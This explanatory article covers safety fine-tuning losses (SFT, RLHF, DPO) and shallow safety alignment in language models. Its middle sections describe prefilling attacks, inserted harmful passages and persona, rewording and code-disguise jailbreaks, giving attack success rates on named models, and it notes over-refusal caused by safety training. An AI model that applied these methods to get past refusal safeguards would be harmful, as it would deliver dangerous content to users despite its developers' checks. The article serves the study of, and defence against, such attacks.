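# Safety training objectives for language models beyond refusal

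## Refusal training and the losses it uses

Developers first train large language models to continue text, using very large collections of it. At that stage, a model will often provide dangerous instructions when asked. Developers therefore add a later stage of safety training, most commonly refusal training. This fine-tunes the model, adjusting its parameters further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, so that it refuses harmful requests. The resulting refusals are very uniform. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat model from Meta, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

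Much of the model's safety depends on that opening. If something makes the answer begin differently, the model often goes on to produce the harmful content. Since about 2024, researchers have proposed training objectives to change this. Some teach a model to break off a harmful answer it has already begun, some penalise it at every position for failing to do so, and others lower the probability of harmful text or alter the model's internal representations. Most modify or add a term to the standard formula for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimization (DPO). Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, still describe current safety training as SFT together with DPO or RLHF.

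### The probability of a response

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Write $x$ for the request and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ for a response of $n$ tokens. The chain rule of probability, with which Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, begin their account of these systems, then gives

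$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $y_{<t}$ denotes the response tokens before position $t$. Because the response's probability is a product, one tiny factor makes the whole response improbable. For example, if the first token of a 300-token harmful answer is nearly impossible, so is the whole answer, whatever the probabilities of the other 299 tokens.

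Training uses the negative logarithm of this quantity, which turns the product into a sum:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The loss of a response is the sum of its tokens' losses. With natural logarithms, a token the model gives probability 1 adds nothing, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. Gradient descent adjusts $\theta$ in small steps to reduce this sum.

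### Supervised fine-tuning on refusals

For SFT, developers collect a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of harmful requests $x$, each with a written refusal $r$, and minimise the average loss of the refusals:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,r)\sim\mathcal{D}} \sum_{t=1}^{|r|} \log \pi_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}).$$

Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, call this "standard safety tuning". The sum includes only the refusal's tokens. The model processes the request as context, but the training code sets the loss on the request's tokens to zero, as Xiao and Zhu explain. SFT rewards the model for imitating the refusal, since the loss is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to each of the refusal's tokens.

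In this example, the request is [harmful request] and the refusal in the data is "I cannot help with that." For simplicity, each word and the full stop counts as one token. The probabilities below are invented but plausible for a model with no safety training.

| Text before the target | Target token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| [harmful request] | I | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| [harmful request] I | cannot | 0.20 | 1.61 |
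| [harmful request] I cannot | help | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| [harmful request] I cannot help | with | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| [harmful request] I cannot help with | that | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| [harmful request] I cannot help with that | . | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The total loss is about 5.7, and the first two tokens account for four fifths of it. Once a sentence has begun "I cannot", the rest is easy to predict from ordinary English usage, so a model already trained on a large amount of English text needs little further training to complete it.

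The harmful answer that the developers want to prevent, "Sure, here is [harmful instructions]", appears nowhere in the data. Training still makes it less likely, because the probabilities at each position add up to one, so the probability of "Sure" has to fall as that of "I" rises from 0.05 towards 1 in the first row. But no row of the table has the request followed by "Sure" or "Sure, here is" as its context, so the model could give any probability to [harmful instructions] after those words and the total would still be 5.7. Training may well shift the probabilities there anyway, since the model uses the same parameters in every context, but the loss determines neither the direction nor the size of the shift.

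Qi and colleagues give the extreme case. Let $h$ be the harmful answer, $h_1$ its first token and $h_{>1}$ the remainder. A model could have

$$\pi_\theta(h_1 \mid x) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \pi_\theta(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1) = 1.$$

The product is zero, so this model never gives the harmful answer on its own. But if the first token is supplied, it generates the rest with probability 1. This model can still have a perfect SFT loss.

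### What makes a loss refusal-only

A refusal-only loss is a safety loss whose only target is a refusal that starts at the first token of the answer. In symbols, the only thing it raises on a harmful request is $\pi_\theta(r \mid x)$. It has no term of the form

$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k}), \qquad k \ge 1,$$

where $h_{\le k}$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer, is a harmful prefix: text already standing in the model's own response when the refusal would have to begin. What the model should do after such a prefix is left unspecified.

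The gap comes from the data as much as from the formula. SFT can train on refusals that begin mid-answer, but datasets seldom contain them because people who write model answers have no reason to start complying and then refuse. Qi and colleagues call such examples unnatural for a human to write. Yuan and colleagues call the resulting pattern "refusal position bias", in which words such as "Sorry" and "I cannot" appear in the first few tokens of the safe responses and almost nowhere else. The models' own answers show the same pattern. Over 800 queries drawn from six kinds of attack, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced refusal words within the first five tokens of 478 responses, and later than that in two.

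### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

With RLHF, people only have to recognise the better of two answers, whereas SFT requires someone to write the right one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied RLHF to GPT-3 to make InstructGPT. Human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

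The procedure usually starts from a model that has been through SFT. That model writes pairs of answers to the same request, and people mark the one they prefer, $y_w$, over the other, $y_l$. A second network, the reward model $r_\phi$, learns to assign each answer a number. Its loss is $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the loss falls as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead. The language model then trains on those scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

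$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The first part is the expected reward of answers that the model itself generates. The second is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen reference model that is normally the SFT model from which training began. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could learn to produce strange text that the reward model overrates, or to repeat a handful of high-scoring answers.

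For safety the reward can simply be the absence of harm. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, writes the objective as a quantity to minimise,

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\text{Harm}(y)] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}),$$

with a harm score between 0 and 1 for each complete response and the model before safety training as the reference. This is the same trade in other units: take the reward to be minus the harm, and $\lambda$ is $1/\beta$.

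RLHF therefore rewards any answer that scores well, whatever its wording, and its formula has no term for refusal. In principle it could teach a model to recover from a harmful opening, but it scores only the model's own answers, and a model that has learned to open with "I cannot" almost never samples such an opening. Qi and colleagues point out that the model then incurs hardly any penalty for what it would do after one. So although its formula is not limited to refusal, RLHF can in practice give a model little more training in recovery than a refusal-only loss does.

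### Direct preference optimization

DPO reaches for the same goal as RLHF with less machinery. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best solution of the RLHF objective implies a reward for every answer, namely $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer is under the trained model than under the reference, plus a constant that depends only on the request. In a comparison of two answers to one request that constant cancels. One can therefore put the language model's own probabilities into the reward model's loss, and train on stored pairs with no separate reward model and no sampling during the run. With a refusal $r$ as the preferred answer and a harmful answer $h$ as the rejected one, the loss is

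$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,r,h)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(h\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(h\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and every pair has a DPO loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss then falls as the gap between the two logarithms widens. The model can widen this gap by making the refusal more likely or the harmful answer less likely.

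Unlike the SFT loss, the DPO loss includes harmful text. Its $\log \pi_\theta(h \mid x)$ term sums the log-probabilities of all the harmful tokens, so training can make [harmful instructions] less likely even after "Sure, here is". The benefit is limited because lowering the probability of the first harmful token alone is enough to widen the margin, and no term raises the probability of a refusal after a harmful prefix. DPO only promotes refusals that start at the first token, so it is still a refusal-only loss.

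### The prefilling attack

The easiest way to exploit the gap is a prefilling attack. The attacker sends a harmful request $x$, starts the model's turn with a harmful prefix $h_{\le k}$ such as "Sure, here is", and lets the model continue. The model then samples its response from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, h_{\le k})$ instead of $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$. This is one of the contexts missing from the table above.

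The attack requires control over the text of the response, which anyone running a model with downloadable weights has. Some commercial services also offered this control to let users steer the format of an answer, and Qi and colleagues cited Anthropic's Claude as an example in 2024. Claude 4.6 and later models do not support prefilled responses, according to a changelog from the software company Agno, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). Removing the feature does not protect open-weight models, however, and some attacks achieve the same effect without it. They search for a string of characters that, when added to the request, makes the model itself likely to begin with "Sure, here is".

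Researchers report the outcome as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that produce a harmful answer under attack. Qi and colleagues measured a rate of 42.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat after only five prefilled tokens. They call the same share the harmfulness rate when there is no attack. They used GPT-4 to judge which answers were harmful, while Yuan and colleagues assessed the answers by hand.

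### Keeping the model useful

A model that replied "I cannot help with that." to every message would do splendidly on a refusal-only loss. Developers guard against this with a retain loss, a second loss on harmless data. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, use plain SFT on ordinary requests and good answers to them, and mix it with the safety loss:

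$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Qi and colleagues set it to 0.2, so harmless data got four fifths of the weight. They had the original model write the harmless answers, which keeps the new model close to its old behaviour and avoids accidentally teaching it a new style. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) replaces the target answers with a KL term, which penalises any change in the model's token probabilities on harmless requests.

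Even with such a term, safety training tends to cause some over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. In *Safety for Whom?*, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to refuse requests for political persuasion, but it also refused legitimate requests more often. Part of the cause may be stock refusal statements. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separated these statements from the reasons given for them in safe training answers, and found that training on the reasons alone reduced false refusals and rarely made the model less safe. The stock statements had encouraged models to react to superficial features of a request.

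Five benchmarks recur in this literature. HEx-PHI is the set of 330 harmful instructions, across 11 categories of misuse, that Qi and colleagues used. HarmBench combines harmful requests with a range of automated attacks and measures how often the attacks succeed. XSTest detects over-refusal with harmless questions that use the vocabulary of harmful ones. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) measures its false refusal rate on these questions. HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning in which the model picks the sensible ending to a short passage, is used to check whether the model has kept its general ability after training. AlpacaEval tests open-ended instructions and gives a win rate, the share of cases in which a judge prefers the model's answer to that of a fixed comparison model. Llama-2-7B-Chat had a win rate of 51.8% against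 the older OpenAI model text-davinci-003 before Qi and colleagues retrained it.

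## What shallow safety alignment means

Prefilling attacks succeed even on models that refuse almost every harmful request when their answers are not prefilled. Qi and colleagues named this weakness shallow safety alignment and traced it to the parts of a response that safety training changes. Their paper won one of three Outstanding Paper awards at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

### Two definitions

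Qi and colleagues call alignment shallow if it primarily changes the base model's token probabilities "only over the very first few output tokens to induce a basic refusal response". The base model is the pre-trained model before any safety training. Deep alignment is the opposite case, in which the model can recover from a harmful start. In symbols, the probability of the remaining harmful answer,

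$$\pi_\theta(h_{>k} \mid x, h_{\le k}),$$

stays low for every prefix length $k$, or at least up to a large one. In their extreme case, where training blocks only the first harmful token, this quantity is 0 at $k=0$ and 1 at $k=1$. An ordinary safety test, which sends harmful requests and reads the answers, only measures $k=0$. The extreme model would pass it perfectly.

Lyu and colleagues define shallow alignment by two conditions. Let $t$ be the number of response tokens already written. Alignment is shallow if, for any small tolerances $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, there are positions $t_1 \le t_2$ such that

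$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p_{\text{data}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{\le t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{\le t})\big] < \varepsilon_1 \quad\text{for } 0\le t<t_1,$$

$$\big\|\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{\le t})-\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{\le t})\big\| < \varepsilon_2 \quad\text{for } t>t_2.$$

Under the first condition, the model's predictions for the opening tokens match the safety training data. Under the second, its predictions late in the response are nearly the same as the base model's. The response $y$ can be a refusal or a harmful answer, and the second condition matters mostly for harmful answers, because the model will still write the end of one if training hasn't changed its predictions there. Training doesn't need to change the predictions for the end of a refusal if the base model already completes refusals properly.

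The definitions differ in what they compare the trained model with and in how many tokens count as shallow. Qi and colleagues compare the model only with the base model, whereas Lyu and colleagues also compare it with the training data, so their definition excludes a model that never learned to refuse. Qi and colleagues' phrase "the very first few" tokens is vague, but it excludes a model that still recovers after 100 harmful tokens. Lyu and colleagues' formal definition could include that model, with $t_2$ somewhere beyond 100, because it sets no upper limit on $t_2$. One could even place $t_2$ after the last token of the longest response, and the second condition would hold automatically. It is therefore more informative to report how many harmful tokens a model can recover from than to call it shallow or deep.

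### The original evidence

Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety might come mostly from the few words of its stock openings. Qi and colleagues tested this by making base models, which had no safety training, begin their answers to the 330 HEx-PHI requests with a refusal phrase. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time without a forced opening, 14.4% after "I apologize", and 2.1% after "I apologize, but I cannot". The longer phrase reduced the rate for Google's Gemma-7B base model from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so those five words made them almost as safe on this test as their safety-trained counterparts.

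This experiment shows that safety training could take a shortcut by changing only the opening. To find out whether it had, the same researchers got a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo to write harmful answers to the 330 requests. They ran the base and chat versions of Llama-2 and Gemma over these answers and compared the two versions' predictions at each position $k$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,h_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,h_{<k})\big).$$

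For example, if the base model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9 and "I" a probability of 0.1 as the first token, while the chat model gives them 0.01 and 0.99, the KL divergence is about 2.2. If the base model gives a later token a probability of 0.90 and the chat model gives it 0.88, with the remainder on a single alternative, the divergence is about 0.002. In both model families, the measured divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

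KL divergence registers any change in the predictions, including changes of tone and format unrelated to safety, whereas a prefilling attack tests the behaviour directly. Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate rose from close to zero with no prefix to 42.1%, 51.5%, 56.1% and 57.0% after 5, 10, 20 and 40 harmful tokens respectively. Most of the increase came within the first five tokens, which is also where the two models' predictions differed most. But the rate levelled off well below 100%, so the model's safety alignment was not as shallow as in the extreme case.

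An attacker does not always need to supply the prefix, because random token choices can also lead an answer away from its usual refusal. Once that happens, little in the later tokens returns the answer to a refusal. When Qi and colleagues varied the settings that control how randomly tokens are picked, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 54.9% of the HEx-PHI requests. Later fine-tuning also changes the first few tokens most, which helps explain how quickly it can erode safety.

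### Newer models

Prefilling still works on many models newer than Llama-2 (2023). Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested much longer prefixes. They fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests and used the beginnings of its answers, which averaged over 3,500 tokens, as prefixes. They then checked the next 50 tokens for a refusal phrase. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, a 25-token prefix reduced refusal rates from about 100% to below 10% on several models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing at longer prefixes, but its refusal rate was below 25% after 100 tokens. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) ranks gpt-oss among the three safest of thirteen model families, so a model can do well in general comparisons and still fail this test.

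A missing refusal phrase does not prove that the continuation was harmful. Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, had a classifier judge the newly generated text instead. They tried a one-line prefix promising step-by-step instructions, and a 500-token prefix taken from a harmful answer to the same request. These are the attack success rates on the 313 requests of StrongREJECT, another harmful-request benchmark:

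| Model | No prefix | One-line prefix | 500-token prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9% | 65.2% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 67.7% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 77.3% | 91.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.0% | 82.7% | 92.3% |

The two 2026 models, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 4 E4B, gave no harmful answers without a prefix, but with one they gave harmful answers more often than the 2024 Llama model did. A second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, put all four rates for the 500-token prefix above 98%. These are small models, and Yang and colleagues switched off the Qwen models' reasoning mode, so the results may not apply to large models that reason before answering.

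Some recent training methods do change predictions for later tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment before a token that commits it to a decision. The trained model's predictions differed from an unaligned model's throughout the assessment, differed most around the decision, and then gradually converged with them. But both models differed from the original base model at every position, because the base model starts answering immediately. How deep the same training appears can therefore depend on the comparison model. This also applies to the KL curves for Llama-2 and Gemma, which compare chat models with base models.

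*SAVeR²* (2026) reports that a reasoning model's divergence from the base model stays high throughout its responses on safety data but is very low on general data. The low divergence on general data makes it unlikely that the model has only changed its style. However, a high KL divergence at a late token shows only that the model's predictions there have changed. A prefilling test is needed to show that the model can now recover. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) still describes deep alignment as an open challenge.

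Harmful text can also derail a model partway through a response that began safely. Lyu and colleagues started a response with part of a genuine refusal, inserted a short harmful passage at a random position, and had the model continue. The attack succeeded more than 75% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B. The responses had often stayed safe for many tokens before the insertion, so a defence that protects only the opening would not have helped. A model needs to be able to recover wherever the harmful text appears.

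### Recognising harm and acting on it

A model might continue a harmful answer because its internal state doesn't mark the text as harmful, or because it does but the signal has too little effect on the output. In the first case training has to teach the model what is harmful, and in the second it has to connect what the model already represents to a refusal. Researchers investigate which explanation holds by studying the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally at each token. One common tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to tell harmful from harmless text using only the activations.

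Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, used a probe on the last token of each request to score its harmfulness, then started the answers with "Sure, here is". On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this prefix cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The harmful requests that the model now answered had an average harm score of 0.975, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests. In three other small models, the corresponding harm scores were between 0.91 and 0.98, and the models still refused at most 5% of harmful requests. The prefix also cut refusals from 100% to 15% in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium.

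The attack could not have changed these scores. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, computes each token's activations from that token and the ones before it, so text added to the answer has no effect on the activations for the request. Kwon established that the models represented the requests as strongly harmful and complied anyway. The probe was also partly tuned to the wording of its training data. It gave AdvBench requests an average of 0.97, but differently worded unsafe questions only 0.49.

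Zhang and colleagues studied what happens after the prefix by inserting, partway through a response, the marker that normally opens the model's turn. Probes on the marker's activations distinguished harmful from harmless responses with over 99.5% accuracy, and consistently did better than probes on the last generated token. Their second experiment is stronger evidence, because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses. They inserted the marker and let the model write up to 20 more tokens. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, Gemma-2-9B refused 90.8% of AdvBench requests with the marker and 0.4% without it. The model could still refuse that late, but rarely did unless the text looked like the start of a new response, as we would expect if training had taught it to refuse only there.

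Yang and colleagues tracked the change token by token. They derived a refusal signal from the directions in the activations that correspond to words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and a harmfulness signal from words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". Scores show how many standard deviations a signal is above or below its average for harmless requests. The table gives mean scores for 572 attacks that used the one-line prefix on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 383 of these attacks succeeded.

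| Signal | Attack | Start of prefix | End of prefix | Model's continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Succeeded | 1.57 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Refusal | Failed | 2.16 | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Harmfulness | Succeeded | 1.55 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| Harmfulness | Failed | 1.56 | 1.57 | 1.80 |

In successful attacks, the refusal signal fell almost to the level of a harmless request, while the harmfulness signal stayed clearly above that level. Yang and colleagues call this refusal-state erosion. The harmfulness signal had also weakened, and its mean score in these attacks was 3.80 just before the answer began. Most of its decline therefore came before or at the first token of the prefix, although the baselines for the two positions differ.

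This observation led them to build J-Anchor, a defence that needs no training. It records both signals just before the answer begins and pushes the refusal signal back up whenever it drops too far. With 500-token prefixes, this reduced attack success to 2.5% or less on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5-4B. On Llama-3.1-8B, pushing the activations in random directions instead left the StrongREJECT rate at 80.5%, which suggests that the loss of the refusal signal helps cause the failure. On Gemma 4 E4B, random directions worked almost as well as the refusal directions, so that model provides weaker evidence for this explanation.

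The prefix can work without disabling a safety mechanism. When Kwon blocked the early part of the response from drawing on the prefix in a base model with no safety training, the share of outputs with harmful content fell from 64% to 25%. Much of the prefix's effect therefore probably comes from the general tendency of language models to continue the text they are given.

Other studies also find that representing harm and refusing are partly separate processes. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the directions for harmfulness and refusal in GPT-OSS (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). But only two of the four models in that study clearly based refusal on harm, and one responded to moral content more broadly. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that even a very large boost to the harm signal does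 not produce a refusal without the attention heads (small components of the network) that carry the refusal signal.

The gap can also appear without a prefix. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes reasoning models whose refusal signal stays strong while they think through a harmful request, then drops sharply at the last tokens before the answer.

In some other attacks, the model fails to recognise the harm, at least at first. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of disguising a request. Asking the model to play a persona left the harmfulness signal intact but suppressed refusal. Rewording the request suppressed the harmfulness signal, and hiding the request in computer code suppressed both. Once the model was writing the harmful answer, the harmfulness signal returned, strongly for the persona and rewording attacks and more weakly for the code attack. The refusal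 signal also returned, but too late to change the answer. This differs from the fading that Yang and colleagues saw, perhaps because the two teams studied different attacks and derived their refusal signals differently. When a disguise hides the harm in a request, a model that can refuse only at the first token has no harmfulness signal to act on at that point. By the time the signal appears, the model would have to stop partway through its answer.

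## Why later tokens receive little learning signal

Three papers give different reasons why safety training changes the later part of an answer so little. Young argues that once the opening has settled whether an answer is harmful, later tokens can't change its score, so the objective gives no signal for adjusting them. Lyu and colleagues argue that the base model can already finish a refusal by itself, so it has little to learn from the later words. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, argue that gradients weaken with distance from the start of the answer. If Young is right, more data or longer training with the usual objective won't help, and developers need a different one.

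### Harm settled by the opening

Young analyses the RLHF objective in which the model minimises $\lambda$ times the expected harm of its own answers plus a KL penalty. Suppose the model has written the first $t$ tokens of an answer. The conditional expected harm is the average harm score over all the ways the model might finish it:

$$H_t(y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{y_{>t}\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\text{Harm}(y)\mid x, y_{\le t}\big].$$

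Before the first token, $H_0$ is the average harm of the model's answers to the request. After the last token, it is the score of the finished answer. Each token moves the value by $\Delta_t = H_t - H_{t-1}$. These moves average zero, because $H_{t-1}$ is already an average over the possible next tokens. Harm information is the average squared move:

$$I_t = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_t^2\big].$$

The sum of $I_t$ over all positions equals the total variance of the harm score, so $I_t$ is the share of the uncertainty about harm that token $t$ resolves. The harm horizon is the smallest $k$ for which $I_t = 0$ at every later position, which means that the first $k$ tokens completely determine the harm score.

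Suppose a model writes two-token answers that begin with "Sorry" half the time and "Sure" the other half. If "Sorry" always leads to a harm of 0 and "Sure" to a harm of 1, then $H_0$ is 0.5, and the first token raises or lowers the expected harm by 0.5. Harm information is 0.25 at the first token and 0 at the second, and the horizon is 1.

Now suppose that, after "Sure", the second token turns the answer back to safety with probability 0.1, and that such answers receive a harm score of 0. The expected harm after "Sure" is then 0.9, and $H_0$ is 0.45. The first token raises or lowers the expected harm by 0.45, so $I_1 = 0.2025$. After "Sure", the second token lowers the expected harm by 0.9 with probability 0.1 or raises it by 0.1 with probability 0.9. The average squared change is 0.09, and since only half of the answers begin with "Sure", $I_2 = 0.045$.

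To connect harm information with learning, Young starts from a standard identity in reinforcement learning:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\text{Harm}(y)\sum_t s_t\Big], \qquad s_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

The vector $s_t$, called the score function, is the direction in which to move the parameters to make token $y_t$ more probable. Averaged over the possible next tokens it is zero, since their probabilities always add up to one. The next step is to write the harm score as $H_0 + \sum_u \Delta_u$ and multiply out. $H_0$ is a constant, so its products with the scores average zero. For the products $\Delta_u s_t$ there are three cases:

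- If $u$ comes before $t$, the text so far already fixes $\Delta_u$, and $s_t$ averages zero.
- If $u$ comes after $t$, the text up to $t$ fixes $s_t$, and $\Delta_u$ averages zero.
- If $u = t$, the product can have a nonzero average.

Only the last case contributes, which gives the gradient theorem:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y)] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\operatorname{Cov}_{y_t\mid y_{<t}}\big(H_t,\, s_t\big)\Big].$$

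A position contributes to the learning signal only if some of its possible tokens lead to more expected harm than others. Beyond the harm horizon, all possible tokens lead to the same expected harm. The covariance of a constant with any variable is zero, so these positions contribute nothing.

In the example, let one parameter set the log-odds of "Sure" against "Sorry" and another set the log-odds of continuing against turning back after "Sure". If the first token fully determines the outcome, the gradients for the two parameters are 0.25 and 0. If the model turns back one time in ten after "Sure", they are 0.225 and 0.045. Young also proves that, in such intermediate cases, the squared length of the gradient from position $t$ is at most $I_t$ times a constant that reflects how strongly the token probabilities respond to the parameters.

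It follows that, for small $\lambda$, the KL divergence that Qi and colleagues measured between the trained and base models should be at most proportional to $\lambda^2 I_t$ at position $t$. It should therefore be high only where the choice of token still affects how harmful the response is.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues had already proved a related result for whole answers in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*: the expected gradient for a request vanishes when the rewards of the model's answers hardly vary, even if those rewards are far from the best possible. Young finds the same effect at individual tokens.

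### Limits of the zero-gradient theorem

The gradient on later tokens is exactly zero only if those tokens carry no information about harm, which is a demanding assumption. Language models compute probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every token at least a tiny probability. An answer that opens with "Sure, here is" must therefore get the same harm score whatever comes next, including "I cannot help with that", and few developers would want a scorer that works this way. If the scorer gives any credit for recovering, later tokens carry some harm information and only the bound applies, which means their gradient is small when recovery is rare.

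A small gradient doesn't imply that the best solution is shallow either. In an appendix, Young derives the best next-token probabilities for positions inside the horizon. Without the added recovery penalty that the paper proposes, the formula becomes

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\; e^{-\lambda H_t(y_{\le t})}.$$

At the second token of the example, the base model's odds of turning back after "Sure" are 1 to 9, and the objective multiplies them by $e^{\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 5$, the probability of recovery rises from 10% to 94%. The standard objective therefore favours recovery, provided that the scorer rewards recovery and the base model sometimes recovers. If the base model turned back only once in a million times, $\lambda$ would have to be about 13.8 to reach even odds.

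Training may never get near this solution. RLHF learns from answers that the model samples, so the token after "Sure" gets a gradient only when the model has written "Sure". Suppose training has cut that opening from 50% of answers to 1%, while the model still goes on to refuse after 10% of those openings. The gradient at the token after "Sure" then falls from 0.045 to 0.0009. The KL penalty there shrinks by the same factor of 50, so the best solution does not change, but the model moves towards it 50 times more slowly.

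*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes the same constraint in a setting where rewards could encourage harmful behaviour. Two base models of about 7 billion parameters learned to exploit one training environment in harmful ways, while chat models of that size showed little or no such behaviour. The paper's explanation is that safety training had made harmful behaviour too rare in the chat models' samples for the reward to reinforce it. Recovery from a harmful opening can likewise be too rare to reinforce.

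Young applies the conclusion to DPO as well, but the gradient theorem averages over the model's own answers, whereas DPO trains on stored ones. For a stored refusal $r$ and harmful answer $h$, the DPO gradient is

$$-\beta w\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(r_t\mid x,r_{<t}) - \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(h_t\mid x,h_{<t})\Big],$$

where $w$ is a single number between 0 and 1 for the whole pair. The 200th harmful token has the same weight as the first, whether or not the harm is already settled. SFT doesn't use a harm score at all. If these two losses also give later tokens little signal, there must be another reason.

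### Refusals that the base model can already finish

One reason, according to Lyu and colleagues, is that the rest of a refusal is easy to predict once it has begun. A network first computes a raw score, or logit, for each token, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the target token has probability $p$, the SFT loss pushes its logit up with a strength of $1-p$. In the earlier example refusal, "I" had a probability of 0.05, so its logit gets a push of 0.95, while "with", at 0.90, gets a push of only 0.10.

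They call the underlying property autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a language model to continue whatever text it has begun. Formally, they assume that for any small $\varepsilon$ there is a position $t_c$ after which the base model gives the actual next token in the safety data a probability above $1-\varepsilon$. If $C$ is an upper limit on how strongly the logits respond to the parameters, each later token's SFT gradient is then smaller than

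$$\frac{C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ this limit is about $0.14C$, whereas a token to which the model assigns almost zero probability can have a gradient of up to $1.41C$. The same limit applies to each token's term in the DPO gradient before it is multiplied by the weight $\beta w$.

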